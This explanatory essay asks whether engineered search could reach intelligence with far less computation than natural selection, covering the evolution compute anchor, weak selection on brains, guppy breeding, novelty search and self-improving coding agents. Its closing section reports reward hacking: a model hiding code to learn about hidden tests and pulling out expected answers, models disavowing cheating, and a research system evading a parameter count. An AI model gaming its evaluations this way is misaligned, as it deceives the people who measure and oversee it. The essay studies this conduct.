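# Why engineered search could be far more efficient than natural selection at producing intelligence

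## What the comparison between evolution and engineering claims

Human intelligence is a product of natural selection, the process by which a population changes because some heritable variants leave more offspring than others. Natural selection had no goal of producing intelligence, and a lineage became more intelligent only where intelligence helped its members reproduce. Several philosophers and computer scientists have concluded from this that if a process without foresight produced the human brain, engineers who aim directly at intelligence should be able to build comparable artificial intelligence (AI) with far less trial and error.

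The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early version of the argument in the 1970s. He pointed out that birds, bats and insects showed heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it, and he thought that brains show the same for machine intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers later made the argument more formal. An existence proof of this kind shows that something is possible but not what resources it requires. Much of the present disagreement is about those resources, because some forecasters treat the computation that evolution used as a rough ceiling on what engineers would need.

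### Natural selection as a search

Natural selection is a search, meaning a process that generates candidates, tests them and keeps the better ones. Offspring inherit their parents' genes with slight differences, which come from copying errors (mutations) and from the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction. Each offspring's life is one evaluation, meaning one test of one candidate. Organisms that do well leave more young, so the gene variants behind their success become more common in the next generation, and the cycle repeats. This process selects only for fitness, the expected number of offspring that an organism leaves. It favors an animal's skill at solving hard problems only if that skill leads to more descendants.

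Animals also learn during their lives, so the slow search over designs is an outer loop, and the learning that each design does is an inner loop. *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021) describes a small computer model with both loops. Its "genome" holds two numbers for each connection in a neural network: the connection's starting strength and how far experience can change it. Each network runs for 400 trials of 50 time steps, and a reward signal alters its connections between trials. The evolutionary loop adjusts only the genome, to improve this lifetime learning.

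Learning can speed up evolution's outer search even though what an individual learns does not enter its genes. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) gives an example in which only one target string counts as success. Letting each candidate string learn for a while before its test greatly improves the search, because a string that starts near the target can then reach it.

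This division of labour also keeps the outer search smaller than it might seem. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimates that the human genome contains about 750 megabytes of information, while the brain it helps to build has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses (connections between neurons). She argues that natural selection searched among compact genomes that code for large brains, a much smaller space than that of all possible large brains.

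People who compare evolution with AI match up the parts in different ways. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence) matches evolution with a training run. In a program that learns to play Pac-Man, the outer algorithm is the learning procedure and the inner one is the player that it edits. In the history of the brain, natural selection is the outer algorithm and the brain's own algorithm is the inner one. It seems at least as natural to match a training run with a lifetime, and evolution with AI research as a whole, in which people propose, try and drop designs over many years. The choice affects any comparison of the resources used, because a research programme includes all the runs that failed and a single training run does not.

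### The evolution anchor

Forecasters compare evolution and engineering by counting computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP measures the size of a job, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a machine or a brain. The quantities differ so widely that it is easier to compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

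Cotra's report asks when training "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, might become affordable. One of her reference points, the evolution anchor, is an estimate of all the computation that animal nervous systems have done since they first appeared. She multiplies two numbers. Neurons emerged roughly 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10^16 seconds. For the computation going on at any one moment she takes the nematode, a tiny worm, as the typical ancestor: about 10^21 animals, each performing about 10^4 FLOP per second, which makes 10^25 FLOP per second. So:

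10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOP per second = 10^41 FLOP

The choice of a worm makes some sense because the population of animals with tiny nervous systems has probably stayed much the same, while there have been billions of people only very recently. Even the brains of seven billion people, at her estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second each, perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, a little less than the nematodes do.

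The exponent is imprecise. Cotra says she has not investigated the inputs very thoroughly, and the nematode population alone is uncertain by a factor of a hundred. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, made an earlier estimate from insects. They assumed 10^25 neurons alive at a time and a billion years of evolution, and found that a computer would need between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP per second to replay all of it in one year. The total is roughly 10^38 to 10^51 FLOP, a range that contains Cotra's figure. Most of the width comes from how detailed the simulation of each neuron is.

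The anchor is far larger than the computation used in any real project. Google's 2022 language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes as 17 orders of magnitude smaller. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky calls the evolution analysis "very conservative", arguing that machine learning can progress much faster than the trial and error of natural selection. Cotra herself thinks it very likely that the amount of computation in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough.

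Her overall forecast has turned out too slow. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, attributes most of the error to algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year where she had assumed about 30%. The mistake doesn't affect the anchor's arithmetic, but it does suggest that AI research, considered as an outer loop, moves faster than she expected.

### Candidates tested and the cost of each test

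The cost of any search of this kind comes down to one formula:

total cost = number of candidates tested × cost of each test

Suppose, for illustration, that the average life in evolutionary history lasted a million seconds, or about twelve days. At 10^4 FLOP per second, one life takes 10^10 FLOP, so the anchor's total of 10^41 FLOP covers 10^31 lives. That number is at least not absurd, since Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have existed on Earth.

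Cotra puts the computation of one human brain from birth to age 32 at about 10^24 FLOP. Evolution's outer loop therefore used 10^17 times as much computation as one human lifetime of learning. That would be enough for 10^17 candidates with human brains to reach age 32, a million times the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived.

The evolutionary outer loops that engineers use today need a far smaller multiple of the inner loop's computation, usually 10^2 to 10^3 times according to *Knowing in Advance When an Evolutionary Outer Loop Will Not Help* (2026). These loops tune the parameters or structure of particular networks, a much more modest task than inventing a brain, so this range doesn't show that a multiple of a thousand would be enough for intelligence. Even at that multiple, an outer loop may not be worth running. The paper proposes first testing the alternatives that need the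 least computation, on the same measure, and this check ruled out the outer loop in both of the cases it analyses. It does not claim that such loops never help.

An engineer can make the search more efficient by testing fewer candidates or by using less computation on each test. Shulman and Bostrom say a programmer could easily avoid mutations that have always been lethal, which natural selection keeps producing. They also think it plausible that a well-designed test could judge an organism's competence in far fewer operations than it takes to simulate its brain for a natural lifespan. An engineer can skip other parts of the search. For example, computers run on electricity, so nobody has to reinvent the molecules that supply cells with energy, whose evolution may have taken a large part of the selection in Earth's history.

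Savings on the two factors multiply only if they are independent. For example, an embryo that dies from a lethal mutation before it grows a nervous system performs almost no neural computation, so removing it from the search eliminates a candidate but saves almost nothing on the evolution anchor. The same problem applies to the molecules of the cell, since they mostly predate neurons and the anchor never included them.

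A test can also take more computation than the anchor counts. The anchor covers only neurons, which natural selection tested in the physical world. An engineer who needs a simulated world must spend computation on that too. Cotra acknowledges that she may also have undercounted because, for very simple ancestors, simulating their DNA could take more computation than simulating their few neurons.

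### Two versions of the evolutionary argument

Shulman and Bostrom separate two arguments that people often treat as one. Both start from the premises that evolution produced human intelligence and that, if it did, the task must be "non-hard" for evolutionary processes, but the arguments differ after that.

The argument from problem difficulty treats evolution's success as evidence about how hard the problem is. If blind search could find an algorithm for intelligence, such algorithms cannot be terribly rare, so engineers will probably find one before too long by some method. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this does not explain why a problem that is manageable for evolution should be manageable for engineers. Optimism about human ingenuity would have to be supported by something outside the evolutionary argument. And someone who is optimistic enough hardly needs evolution as evidence,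 since clever engineers might solve even problems that blind search could not.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms takes the comparison more literally. It holds that computers will soon be fast enough to re-run the relevant part of natural selection, using programs that mutate and select candidate designs. This turns the premise about engineers into a question of computing power. In 2012 the fastest supercomputer managed 10^16 FLOP per second, and Shulman and Bostrom concluded that even another century of steady hardware improvement would not be enough. The argument therefore depends on how much more efficient the search can be than natural selection. They declined to estimate this, and wrote that it was unclear whether the savings would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

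The premise that the two versions share is also open to doubt. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. The inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them. Success on Earth is thus weak evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because nobody is around to observe the failures. If it took a thousand Earths on average to produce one intelligent species, a re-run of evolution would take an expected 10^44 FLOP, and the evolution anchor would include only the successful attempt.

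How much this should worry a forecaster depends on an unsettled question in the theory of observation selection, which studies how to reason from evidence that only an existing observer could have. On one approach, one's own existence favours hypotheses with many observers, which all but rules out the pessimistic scenario. Shulman and Bostrom think some readers will object to drawing so strong a conclusion from such thin premises. The main alternative relies on the evolutionary record, especially abilities that evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also have large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows and elephants developed impressive abilities on separate branches too. This counts against the idea that complex learning was a fluke. It is weaker evidence about the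 last step to human-level ability, which has no known parallel, and about lucky features that the common ancestor already had. Shulman and Bostrom find that the record excludes many particular ways in which intelligence could be very hard to evolve, but does not exclude the possibility altogether.

For a forecaster, the two versions imply different kinds of compute savings. Engineers could re-run evolution more cleverly, with an outer loop that still mutates and selects but wastes less. A forecaster would then start from 10^41 FLOP and subtract each saving. Or engineers could reach intelligence by another route, such as working out a design from first principles or adjusting a network with gradients, which indicate how a small change to each of the network's numbers would affect the result. The evolution anchor is then of little use for estimating how much compute they would need. It is at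 most a fallback estimate, based on a method known to have worked once.

### Efficient searches and efficient products

Even a wasteful search could well produce a wing or a brain that no engineer can match if it runs for hundreds of millions of years. Cotra reports a brief comparison by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who found that human technologies tended to be one to three orders of magnitude worse than their natural counterparts in energy consumption and three to five orders of magnitude worse in manufacturing cost. These figures compare finished products and don't measure how many organisms lived and died to produce the natural designs, so they don't show that evolution searches more efficiently than engineers do.

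AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, shows the opposite combination. Its training took about 10^23 FLOP, which at the anchor's rate of 10^25 FLOP per second equals a hundredth of a second of evolutionary history. Cotra observes that if engineered search were no more efficient than natural selection, such a system should be about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which are believed to have been tiny and jellyfish-like. AlphaStar does better than that at StarCraft, though StarCraft is one game and an animal has to do many things. But it learned very inefficiently, needing the equivalent of 400,000 years of play, while human professionals generally need a few years of practice.

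The efficiency of the product affects how much compute the search needs, because testing a candidate means running it. Cotra's central guess is that a transformative model would use about 10^16 FLOP for each second of human-equivalent experience, ten times her figure for the brain. If she is right, each second of testing takes ten times as much compute as it would with a candidate as efficient as the brain, and the engineer must make up that factor of ten by testing fewer candidates or testing them for less time.

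## How weakly natural selection favoured intelligence

Natural selection acts only on how many offspring an animal leaves, so it tested intelligence indirectly at best. That number also depended on disease resistance, digestion, luck and many other things. Where cognition had little effect on the number of offspring, that number gave almost no information about which brains were better. The more weakly natural selection favoured cognition, the more computation an engineer could save by testing problem-solving directly.

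### Selection spent on other traits

Shulman and Bostrom write that much of natural selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence. One of their examples is the contest between immune systems and parasites. When a population evolves better defences, the parasites that get past them leave more offspring, and the population may soon be as sick as before. Such selection can continue indefinitely, and kill a large share of every generation, without making any animal more intelligent.

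Shulman developed the point in his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. For most of history, a very large share of people died of infectious disease, and famine made it worse. A slightly better immune system, or a body that needed 20% less food, could decide whether a person survived. A slightly better hunting plan would rarely matter as much, and even a good planner benefited from being strong enough to throw a spear hard.

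Selection is also needed just to maintain existing brain function. Every generation brings new harmful mutations, some of which damage brain function while others weaken resistance to malaria. Natural selection removes a mutation faster the more it reduces fitness, so if malaria kills more people than slightly impaired thinking does, mutations that impair thinking last longer than those that weaken malaria resistance. And when a useful variant spreads quickly, as some did when people adapted to farming, it can carry along harmful variants near it on the same stretch of DNA.

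Some selection for survival also acted on cognition, because animals use their brains to find food, avoid predators and choose mates. Shulman and Bostrom say that only a small portion of selection on Earth was for intelligence, but they don't estimate the share, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure it over 600 million years.

### Why larger brains often did not pay

Intelligence has drawbacks that can cancel its benefits. The most obvious is the energy the brain uses. Leonard, Snodgrass and Robertson estimate that the brain accounts for 20% to 25% of the energy the body uses at rest in adult humans, 8% to 10% in other primates and 3% to 5% in other mammals. Yet a human at rest uses no more energy than other mammals of the same size, so the human brain's larger share leaves less for the rest of the body.

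The same constraint may explain why gorillas, with their huge bodies, don't have the largest brains among primates. According to *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, a brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons. Raw food yields few calories and an ape can feed for only so many hours a day, so it can support a very large body or a great many neurons but not both. Cooking probably helped human ancestors past this limit, since cooked food is easier to digest. Isler and van Schaik suggest in *How Humans Evolved Large Brains* that if better cognition helps nearly every primate in some way, the differences in brain size among living species may mostly reflect how well each species can avoid the drawbacks of a larger brain.

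A large brain also takes time to grow and to fill with useful knowledge, and the animal may die first. Shulman's example is a small mammal or lizard with a 50% chance of dying every few months. If the interval is three months, half the animals survive a three-month childhood, but only one in 1,024 (2^10) survives a 30-month childhood and can use what it learned.

AI developers face a much milder trade-off, because a training run ten times as long costs roughly ten times as much and carries no risk of being cut short by a predator. Shulman concludes that animals are severely under-trained by comparison, though he adds that brains learned more efficiently than the AI models of the time.

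He thinks the advantages and disadvantages of more cognitive ability are close to balanced even for humans. Brain size among living people has a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of about 10%, and it has a correlation of 0.25 to 0.3 with cognitive ability. He calculates that doubling the brain's size would raise ability by about two standard deviations and raise the brain's energy use from about 20% to about 40% of the body's present energy budget. The gain in ability is much more speculative than the increase in energy use, because a modest correlation among ordinary brains is a poor guide to what a doubled one could do.

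In 1995 the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which holds that the human gut shrank as the brain grew because both use a lot of energy. The human digestive tract is smaller than expected for a primate of our size. But Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011), in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, tested the idea on 100 mammal species, including 23 primates, and did not find the trade-off. After they controlled for fat-free body mass, species with larger brains did not have smaller guts or a reduction in any other energy-intensive organ, though these species did tend to have less fat. *Physical Activity Protects the Human Brain against Metabolic Stress* treats this result as a refutation of the hypothesis.

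The expensive tissue hypothesis has more support outside mammals. Tsuboi, Husby and colleagues (2014), in *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis*, found that among the cichlid fishes of Lake Tanganyika, species with larger brains have smaller guts and invest more in each of their young. Having a smaller gut therefore seems to be one way to meet a larger brain's energy needs, not a general rule. Brains need a lot of energy whether or not the gut shrinks to compensate. Isler and van Schaik (2006), in *Metabolic costs of brain size evolution*, found that larger-brained mammals tend to have higher resting metabolic rates for their size, which suggests that some species support their brains by using more energy overall.

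Brains can also shrink. *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions* reports that American deer mice and African vlei rats from high mountains had smaller brains than their relatives lower down. The proposed reason is that oxygen and food energy are harder to supply at altitude, so a brain of the same size is harder to sustain. Altitude changes many other things too, but it is at least suggestive that two separate rodent lineages changed in the same direction.

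### The breeder's equation

Biologists predict how fast selection will change a measurable trait with the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S

The selection differential, S, is the average trait value of the parents, weighted by their number of offspring, minus the average of the whole population. The heritability, h², is the fraction of that difference that the offspring inherit. The response, R, is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next.

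Suppose that the average brain in a population weighs 1,000 grams, the parents' brains average 1,050 grams, and h² is 0.4. Then S is 50 grams and R is 0.4 × 50 = 20 grams, so the next generation's brains average 1,020 grams, an increase of 2%. If larger-brained animals had no more offspring than the others, S would be zero and the average would stay the same, however many animals lived and died.

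This form of the equation considers only one trait. In laboratory animals, selection on body size alone also changes brain size, because some of the same genes influence both. Some of the brain growth in any lineage may therefore be a by-product of selection for larger bodies, and such selection is even less like a search for intelligence.

### Breeding guppies for larger brains

Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, describe and defend an artificial selection experiment on guppies, small freshwater fish, descended from a river population in Trinidad. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity* gives the procedure. They set up three separate populations of 75 breeding pairs each. Weighing a brain means killing the fish, so they let every pair breed at least twice before dissecting the parents. They scored each fish by comparing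 its brain weight with the weight expected for its length, then added the scores of the male and female in each pair. They bred a large-brained line from the offspring of the top 25% of pairs and a small-brained line from the offspring of the bottom 25%.

After two generations the lines differed by 9% in relative brain size. All three populations responded in the same way, and *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* infers from the speed of the response that the wild fish already carried the relevant genetic variation, so the breeders didn't have to wait for new mutations.

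The larger-brained fish seem to have learned better, at least on some tests. Large-brained females beat small-brained ones at a learning task. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *A larger brain confers a benefit*, found that large-brained males were quicker to learn the route through a maze to a female. Healy and Rowe disputed the inference from larger brains to better learning, and the breeders rejected their criticism. A later study gives the critics some support. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* tested 96 females from the seventh generation on a task in which the rewarded choice kept switching, and found that brain size did not predict how the fish went about learning.

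Breeding for larger brains also left the fish with smaller guts and fewer offspring. Follow-up work on feeding found that the large-brained fish did not digest food more efficiently to compensate, and that the females grew more slowly in their first ten weeks. This may explain why wild guppies had the genetic variation for larger brains but had not evolved them. In the river, selection would disfavour a fish that learned faster but had fewer young, whereas the breeders chose their fish by brain weight and accepted the other effects. They were still selecting for brain size rather than learning, which an engineer could select for directly.

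In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, Aiello said she was "a bit concerned with extending the conclusion beyond guppies" and would like to see similar work on mammals such as mice.

### How fast hominin brains grew

Hominins are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from the chimpanzee lineage. Their brains have roughly tripled in size over about 3 million years, starting from the australopithecines, upright-walking relatives with brains about the size of a chimpanzee's. At 25 years per generation, 3 million years is 120,000 generations. The average growth per generation is therefore:

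ln 3 / 120,000 ≈ 1.1 / 120,000 ≈ 0.00001, or about 0.001%

For a brain of 1,000 grams, the hominin rate is a hundredth of a gram per generation. After two generations, the guppy lines differed by 9% in relative brain size. If both lines changed equally, each changed by a little over 2% per generation, more than 2,000 times the hominin rate.

The breeder's equation can also be used to calculate the strength of selection from the response. With a heritability of 0.5, a response of about 0.01 grams requires a selection differential of only 0.02 grams, meaning that hominin parents needed brains heavier than average by about the weight of a grain of rice.

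Lande (1976), in *Natural Selection and Random Genetic Drift in Phenotypic Evolution*, calculated the minimum selective mortality needed to produce a given evolutionary change. In his model, a fixed proportion of individuals at one extreme of a trait fail to reproduce, and everyone else reproduces equally. He applied it to the teeth of fossil mammals and found that the minimum was "exceedingly small". If brain size has a standard deviation of 10% and a heritability of 0.5, the same method implies that hominin brains could have grown as they did if, in each generation, only the roughly one in 20,000 individuals with the smallest brains had left no offspring.

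These figures measure net selection, so they don't imply that cognition was useless to hominins. A hunter might have benefited a good deal from a slightly larger brain but lost nearly as much because that brain needed more food, and the fossil record would show only the small difference. The calculation shows how little of the selection acting on hominins went into increasing brain size.

The comparison with guppies needs a larger correction, because evolution almost always looks faster when biologists measure it over a short interval. A trait can change quickly for a few generations and then change back, so most of the change cancels out over a long period. Why Evolution Is True's *Want evolutionary change?* (2011) summarises a survey by Uyeda and colleagues, who combined field studies, fossils and comparisons between species to track body size over periods of up to ten million years. They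 found that lasting differences took about a million years to build up.

The guppies' response to selection slowed. The gap between the lines was 9% after two generations and, according to *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size*, 13.6% after four, so the second pair of generations added only about half as much as the first. At the initial rate, a guppy's brain would triple in about 50 generations, but we shouldn't expect that rate to last. The factor of 2,000 is therefore not an estimate of how much faster engineers could produce intelligence. Some of that difference in speed is real, however, because a breeder keeps selecting in one direction and nature often doesn't.

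### Drift and stabilising selection

A slow trend can occur without selection. In genetic drift, the frequency of gene variants changes by chance, and over many generations this can change the average of a trait substantially. Lande found that drift had a significant probability of producing the changes he saw in fossil teeth, even in very large populations.

Drift does not explain the growth of hominin brains so easily. If the standard deviation of brain size is 10%, a tripling amounts to about 11 standard deviations. With about 10,000 breeding individuals in each generation and a heritability of 0.5, drift over 120,000 generations would typically have moved the average by two or three standard deviations. Chance may well have contributed, but a change of 11 needs another cause, and weak selection would be enough if it lasted long enough.

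Most mammals show the opposite pattern. The geneticist Michael Lynch compared the rate of change in mammal skulls with the rate that mutation and drift alone would produce, and reported in 1990 that most skulls had changed more slowly. Walsh (2016) explains in lecture notes that divergence well below the rate expected from drift is evidence of stabilising selection, in which individuals far from the current average do worse and the average changes little. Divergence above that rate suggests that selection has pushed lineages apart.

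For the evolution anchor, Lynch's result matters more than the slowness of change, because it suggests that selection often acted on skulls but mostly preserved existing designs. A search that uses most of its tests to reject departures from the current design will not explore many new ones. Skulls are only a partial guide to brains, since a lineage can change its neural wiring without changing the shape of the bone around it.

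### Stronger selection in the human lineage

Humans may be an exception. In *Human skull shape evolved faster than any of the apes*, Hawks discusses a comparison of living apes that found that skull shape changed fastest on the human branch. Several researchers have argued that selection for cognition became unusually strong on that branch.

*Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) models which brain and body sizes would evolve under different pressures, given the energy that brain tissue uses. The model produced brains and bodies of human size when 60% of individuals' challenges were ecological, such as finding food, 30% required cooperation, and 10% came from competition between groups. Competition between individuals contributed little. The model shows that a mixture of ordinary pressures could have been enough for a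 human-sized brain to evolve. It does not establish that hominins faced that mixture, and other combinations might lead to the same size.

Shulman describes a feedback loop that would have strengthened selection for intelligence over time. Language and technology let children learn more from the people around them, which made a larger brain more useful. Better tools and fire supplied the energy for it, and lower mortality made a long childhood less risky. These changes would have reduced several of the disadvantages that kept other animals' brains small. Other social species also have larger brains on average, but in his view they could not retain their discoveries well enough to sustain the process.

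Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that two rival humans are much more likely than two rival scorpions to differ in fitness because of their brains, and less likely to differ because of their armour. In his view, selection on cognition grew stronger as competition came to depend more on it. He thinks it extremely plausible that selection on brains intensified greatly among hominins, and treats an increase of a thousandfold or more as a serious possibility.

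He sees a problem with this, because intense selection might have produced something new, yet human brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains, with a bigger prefrontal cortex and probably many small adjustments. He explains this by arguing that complex changes must happen in sequence. If one gene variant is useful only in the presence of another, selection can't favour it until the other has become common. Stronger selection speeds up each step, but the steps must still happen in order, and only a few hundred thousand generations separate humans from chimpanzees.

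Strong selection is also compatible with the slow growth calculated above. Selection may have acted more on how brains worked than on their size, and hominins may have needed steady selection just to remove harmful mutations. A forecaster who relies on brain size alone would miss both kinds of selection.

Even if selection for cognition was intense throughout hominin history, that period accounts for very little of the computation in the evolution anchor. Shulman and Bostrom put the human population before farming at fewer than 10^7. If each of those brains performed 10^15 FLOP per second, the figure Cotra uses, then 3 million years (about 10^14 seconds) comes to at most 10^36 FLOP, or one part in 100,000 of the anchor's 10^41. Nearly all of the anchor's computation took place in animals such as worms, in which selection for anything like human reasoning was weak or absent. However, a forecaster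 can't simply discard this earlier computation, because the brains that hominins enlarged evolved during that period.

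## What an explicit objective buys, and how it can mislead

Natural selection favoured intelligence only weakly and indirectly, so an obvious improvement is for engineers to score it directly. The score becomes the objective, the quantity the search is set up to increase. The case for doing this assumes that engineers can measure intelligence, that a search can raise the score in small steps, and that higher-scoring systems will be more capable in general.

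### What direct scoring saves

A rough calculation shows how noisy the number of offspring is as a measure of a brain. Suppose, for illustration, that animals have two offspring on average and that chance alone makes the number vary, with a variance of two. A gene variant that improves the brain and thereby gives its carriers 1% more offspring adds only 0.02 to their average. Someone who wanted to detect this difference by counting offspring would need roughly:

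number in each group ≈ 8 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

This comes to 40,000 carriers and 40,000 non-carriers. If the same variant raised scores on a reasoning test by a tenth of a standard deviation, 800 animals in each group would be enough, one fiftieth as many. If the variant gave its carriers only 0.1% more offspring, detecting its effect by counting offspring would take 4 million animals in each group, while the test would still take 800. The required number depends on the inverse square of the difference, so selection that is ten times weaker makes the ratio between the two group sizes a hundred times larger. The inputs are invented, and natural selection doesn't make comparisons of this kind, but the same random variation in offspring number affects which variants spread.

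Each test could also take far less computation than a lifetime, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest. At Cotra's estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second for a human brain, a one-hour test takes 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP, about 280,000 times less than the 10^24 FLOP of a life up to age 32. The real reduction would be much smaller, because a brain-like candidate has to learn before a test is informative, and the learning takes most of the computation. Short tests help most when candidates need little learning, or when early results predict later ones.

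*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that saves computation in this way. A program uses a language model to rewrite its own code and become a better programmer. The model stays fixed, so new versions need no training. Each new version first tries 10 programming tasks, and those that can still edit code try 50 more. A version tries another 140 only if it solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two so far. Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software, rose from 20% to 50%. Even with the short tests, a run took about two weeks.

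A test also has to distinguish between weak candidates. A worm would score zero on a test of abstract reasoning, and so would a slightly better worm, so the search would have no basis for choosing between them. Shulman and Bostrom therefore suggest a smooth series of increasingly difficult intelligence tests. They also suggest an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning and general problem-solving more than fast reflexes or excellent eyesight.

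### When the path to the goal lowers the score

Graded tests work only if the steps that lead to intelligence also raise the score, and the history of life doesn't show that they do. Every human ancestor was fit enough to reproduce, but each one wouldn't necessarily have done better than its parents on an intelligence test.

Researchers who study evolutionary algorithms call a problem deceptive when following the score leads a search away from the solution. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when a person pulls their fingers apart. To get free, the person has to push their fingers together first, which seems to make things worse.

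One experiment on how an explicit objective can mislead a search used a simulated robot in two mazes. A small neural network controlled the robot, using six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest obstacle and four that indicated the direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm began with simple networks, mutated and recombined them, and gradually added connections. In one version, a robot's score depended on how close it was to the goal when its time ran out. Both mazes had dead ends near the goal, and a robot that stopped in one scored better than a robot partway along the correct but longer route.

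The other version, novelty search, ignored the goal. It scored a robot by how far its final position was from the final positions of other robots, both in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones that had been unusual in their time:

novelty = average distance to the k nearest final positions

Here k is a fixed number that the experimenter chooses. The program checked whether a robot had reached the goal only to know when to stop. As a control, Lehman and Stanley also ran the algorithm with random scores.

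| Maze | Scored by closeness to the goal | Scored by novelty | Scored at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs succeeded | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not reported |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average and the goal-driven search needed about 56,000. On the hard maze, scoring robots by their distance from the goal worked no better than scoring them at random. *Abandoning Objectives* also reports that simulated two-legged robots evolved with novelty search walked 4.0 metres on average, while those selected for distance walked 2.9 metres.

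Novelty search has its own weakness. In the maze without outer walls, a robot could always reach somewhere new by wandering farther into the empty space outside, so it had no need to learn its way around the maze. Novelty search also relied on the experimenters' judgement about which differences between robots mattered. When they compared robots only by distance from the goal, so that two robots on opposite sides of it could count as the same, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) tested harder mazes. Novelty search solved the "very hard" one in 85 of 100 runs and an "extremely hard" one in 48, and goal-driven search solved neither.

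These experiments show that a sensible-looking objective can be useless. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that objectives become less informative as they become more ambitious, and human-level intelligence is a very ambitious one. But the problems tested were tiny, and intelligent behaviour can vary in far more ways than the final position of a robot in a walled maze. The results therefore don't imply that engineers should search for intelligence by rewarding novelty alone, and Lehman and Stanley themselves say that novelty search isn't simply "better".

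The same argument affects estimates of how much of evolution's effort was wasted. Some biologists think, controversially, that life became more complex mostly without selection for complexity, and that strong selection can even prevent complexity by removing the intermediate forms. Lehman and Stanley suggest that evolution can be seen partly as a passive search for novelty, in which a lineage can try any way of living as long as its members reproduce, though they acknowledge there is no evidence that evolution explicitly seeks novelty. If they are right, some of the selection on traits unrelated to intelligence may have produced features that intelligence later needed. A forecaster who counts all of it as waste would then make the discount too large.

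Engineers can keep an explicit objective and still guard against being misled by it. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps every version that can still edit code. It usually builds on versions that have scored well and have few descendants, but any version it keeps has some chance of being chosen. Two ancestors of its best agent on SWE-bench scored lower than their own parents. When Zhang and colleagues made the program always build on its latest working version, it made less progress, because one bad change made later improvements harder.

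### When the score rises without the ability

Whether a higher score brings general ability depends on how well the score represents it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by running their best agents on benchmarks that had not been used to select them. The agent selected on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of the tasks on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. The agent selected on Polyglot showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, solving 24.5% of the tasks compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. Some of the improvement was therefore general, at least within programming.

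A candidate's benchmark score can also be a poor guide to how well its descendants will perform. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, whose developers found that an agent's benchmark performance did not match its potential for self-improvement. Their program scores an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs.

Proxy failure is a more serious problem, in which a system raises its score without gaining the ability that the score is meant to measure. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, found a clear case when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR uses such tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same setup. On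 one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR's usual method counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, and leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours with a huge margin of error. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Other benchmark results and the long-term trend suggested to METR that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing systems, so the highest figure probably reflects cheating much more than skill. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI reviewed the report, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

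METR was testing a finished model. A search that used the same score without checking for cheating would suffer more from it, because it would keep the candidates that cheated best and build on them. Asking a model to solve the task properly may not prevent cheating. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the models showed they understood that users did not want them to cheat, and disavowed cheating when asked about it.

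*Infinity Machine* (2026) reports a simpler case from an automated research system. The system had to solve one problem with as few parameters (adjustable numbers) as possible, and it was stuck at six. In its next session it "reached one parameter" after two and a half minutes, by rewriting four of the parameters as constants in the program's code, where the scoring no longer counted them.

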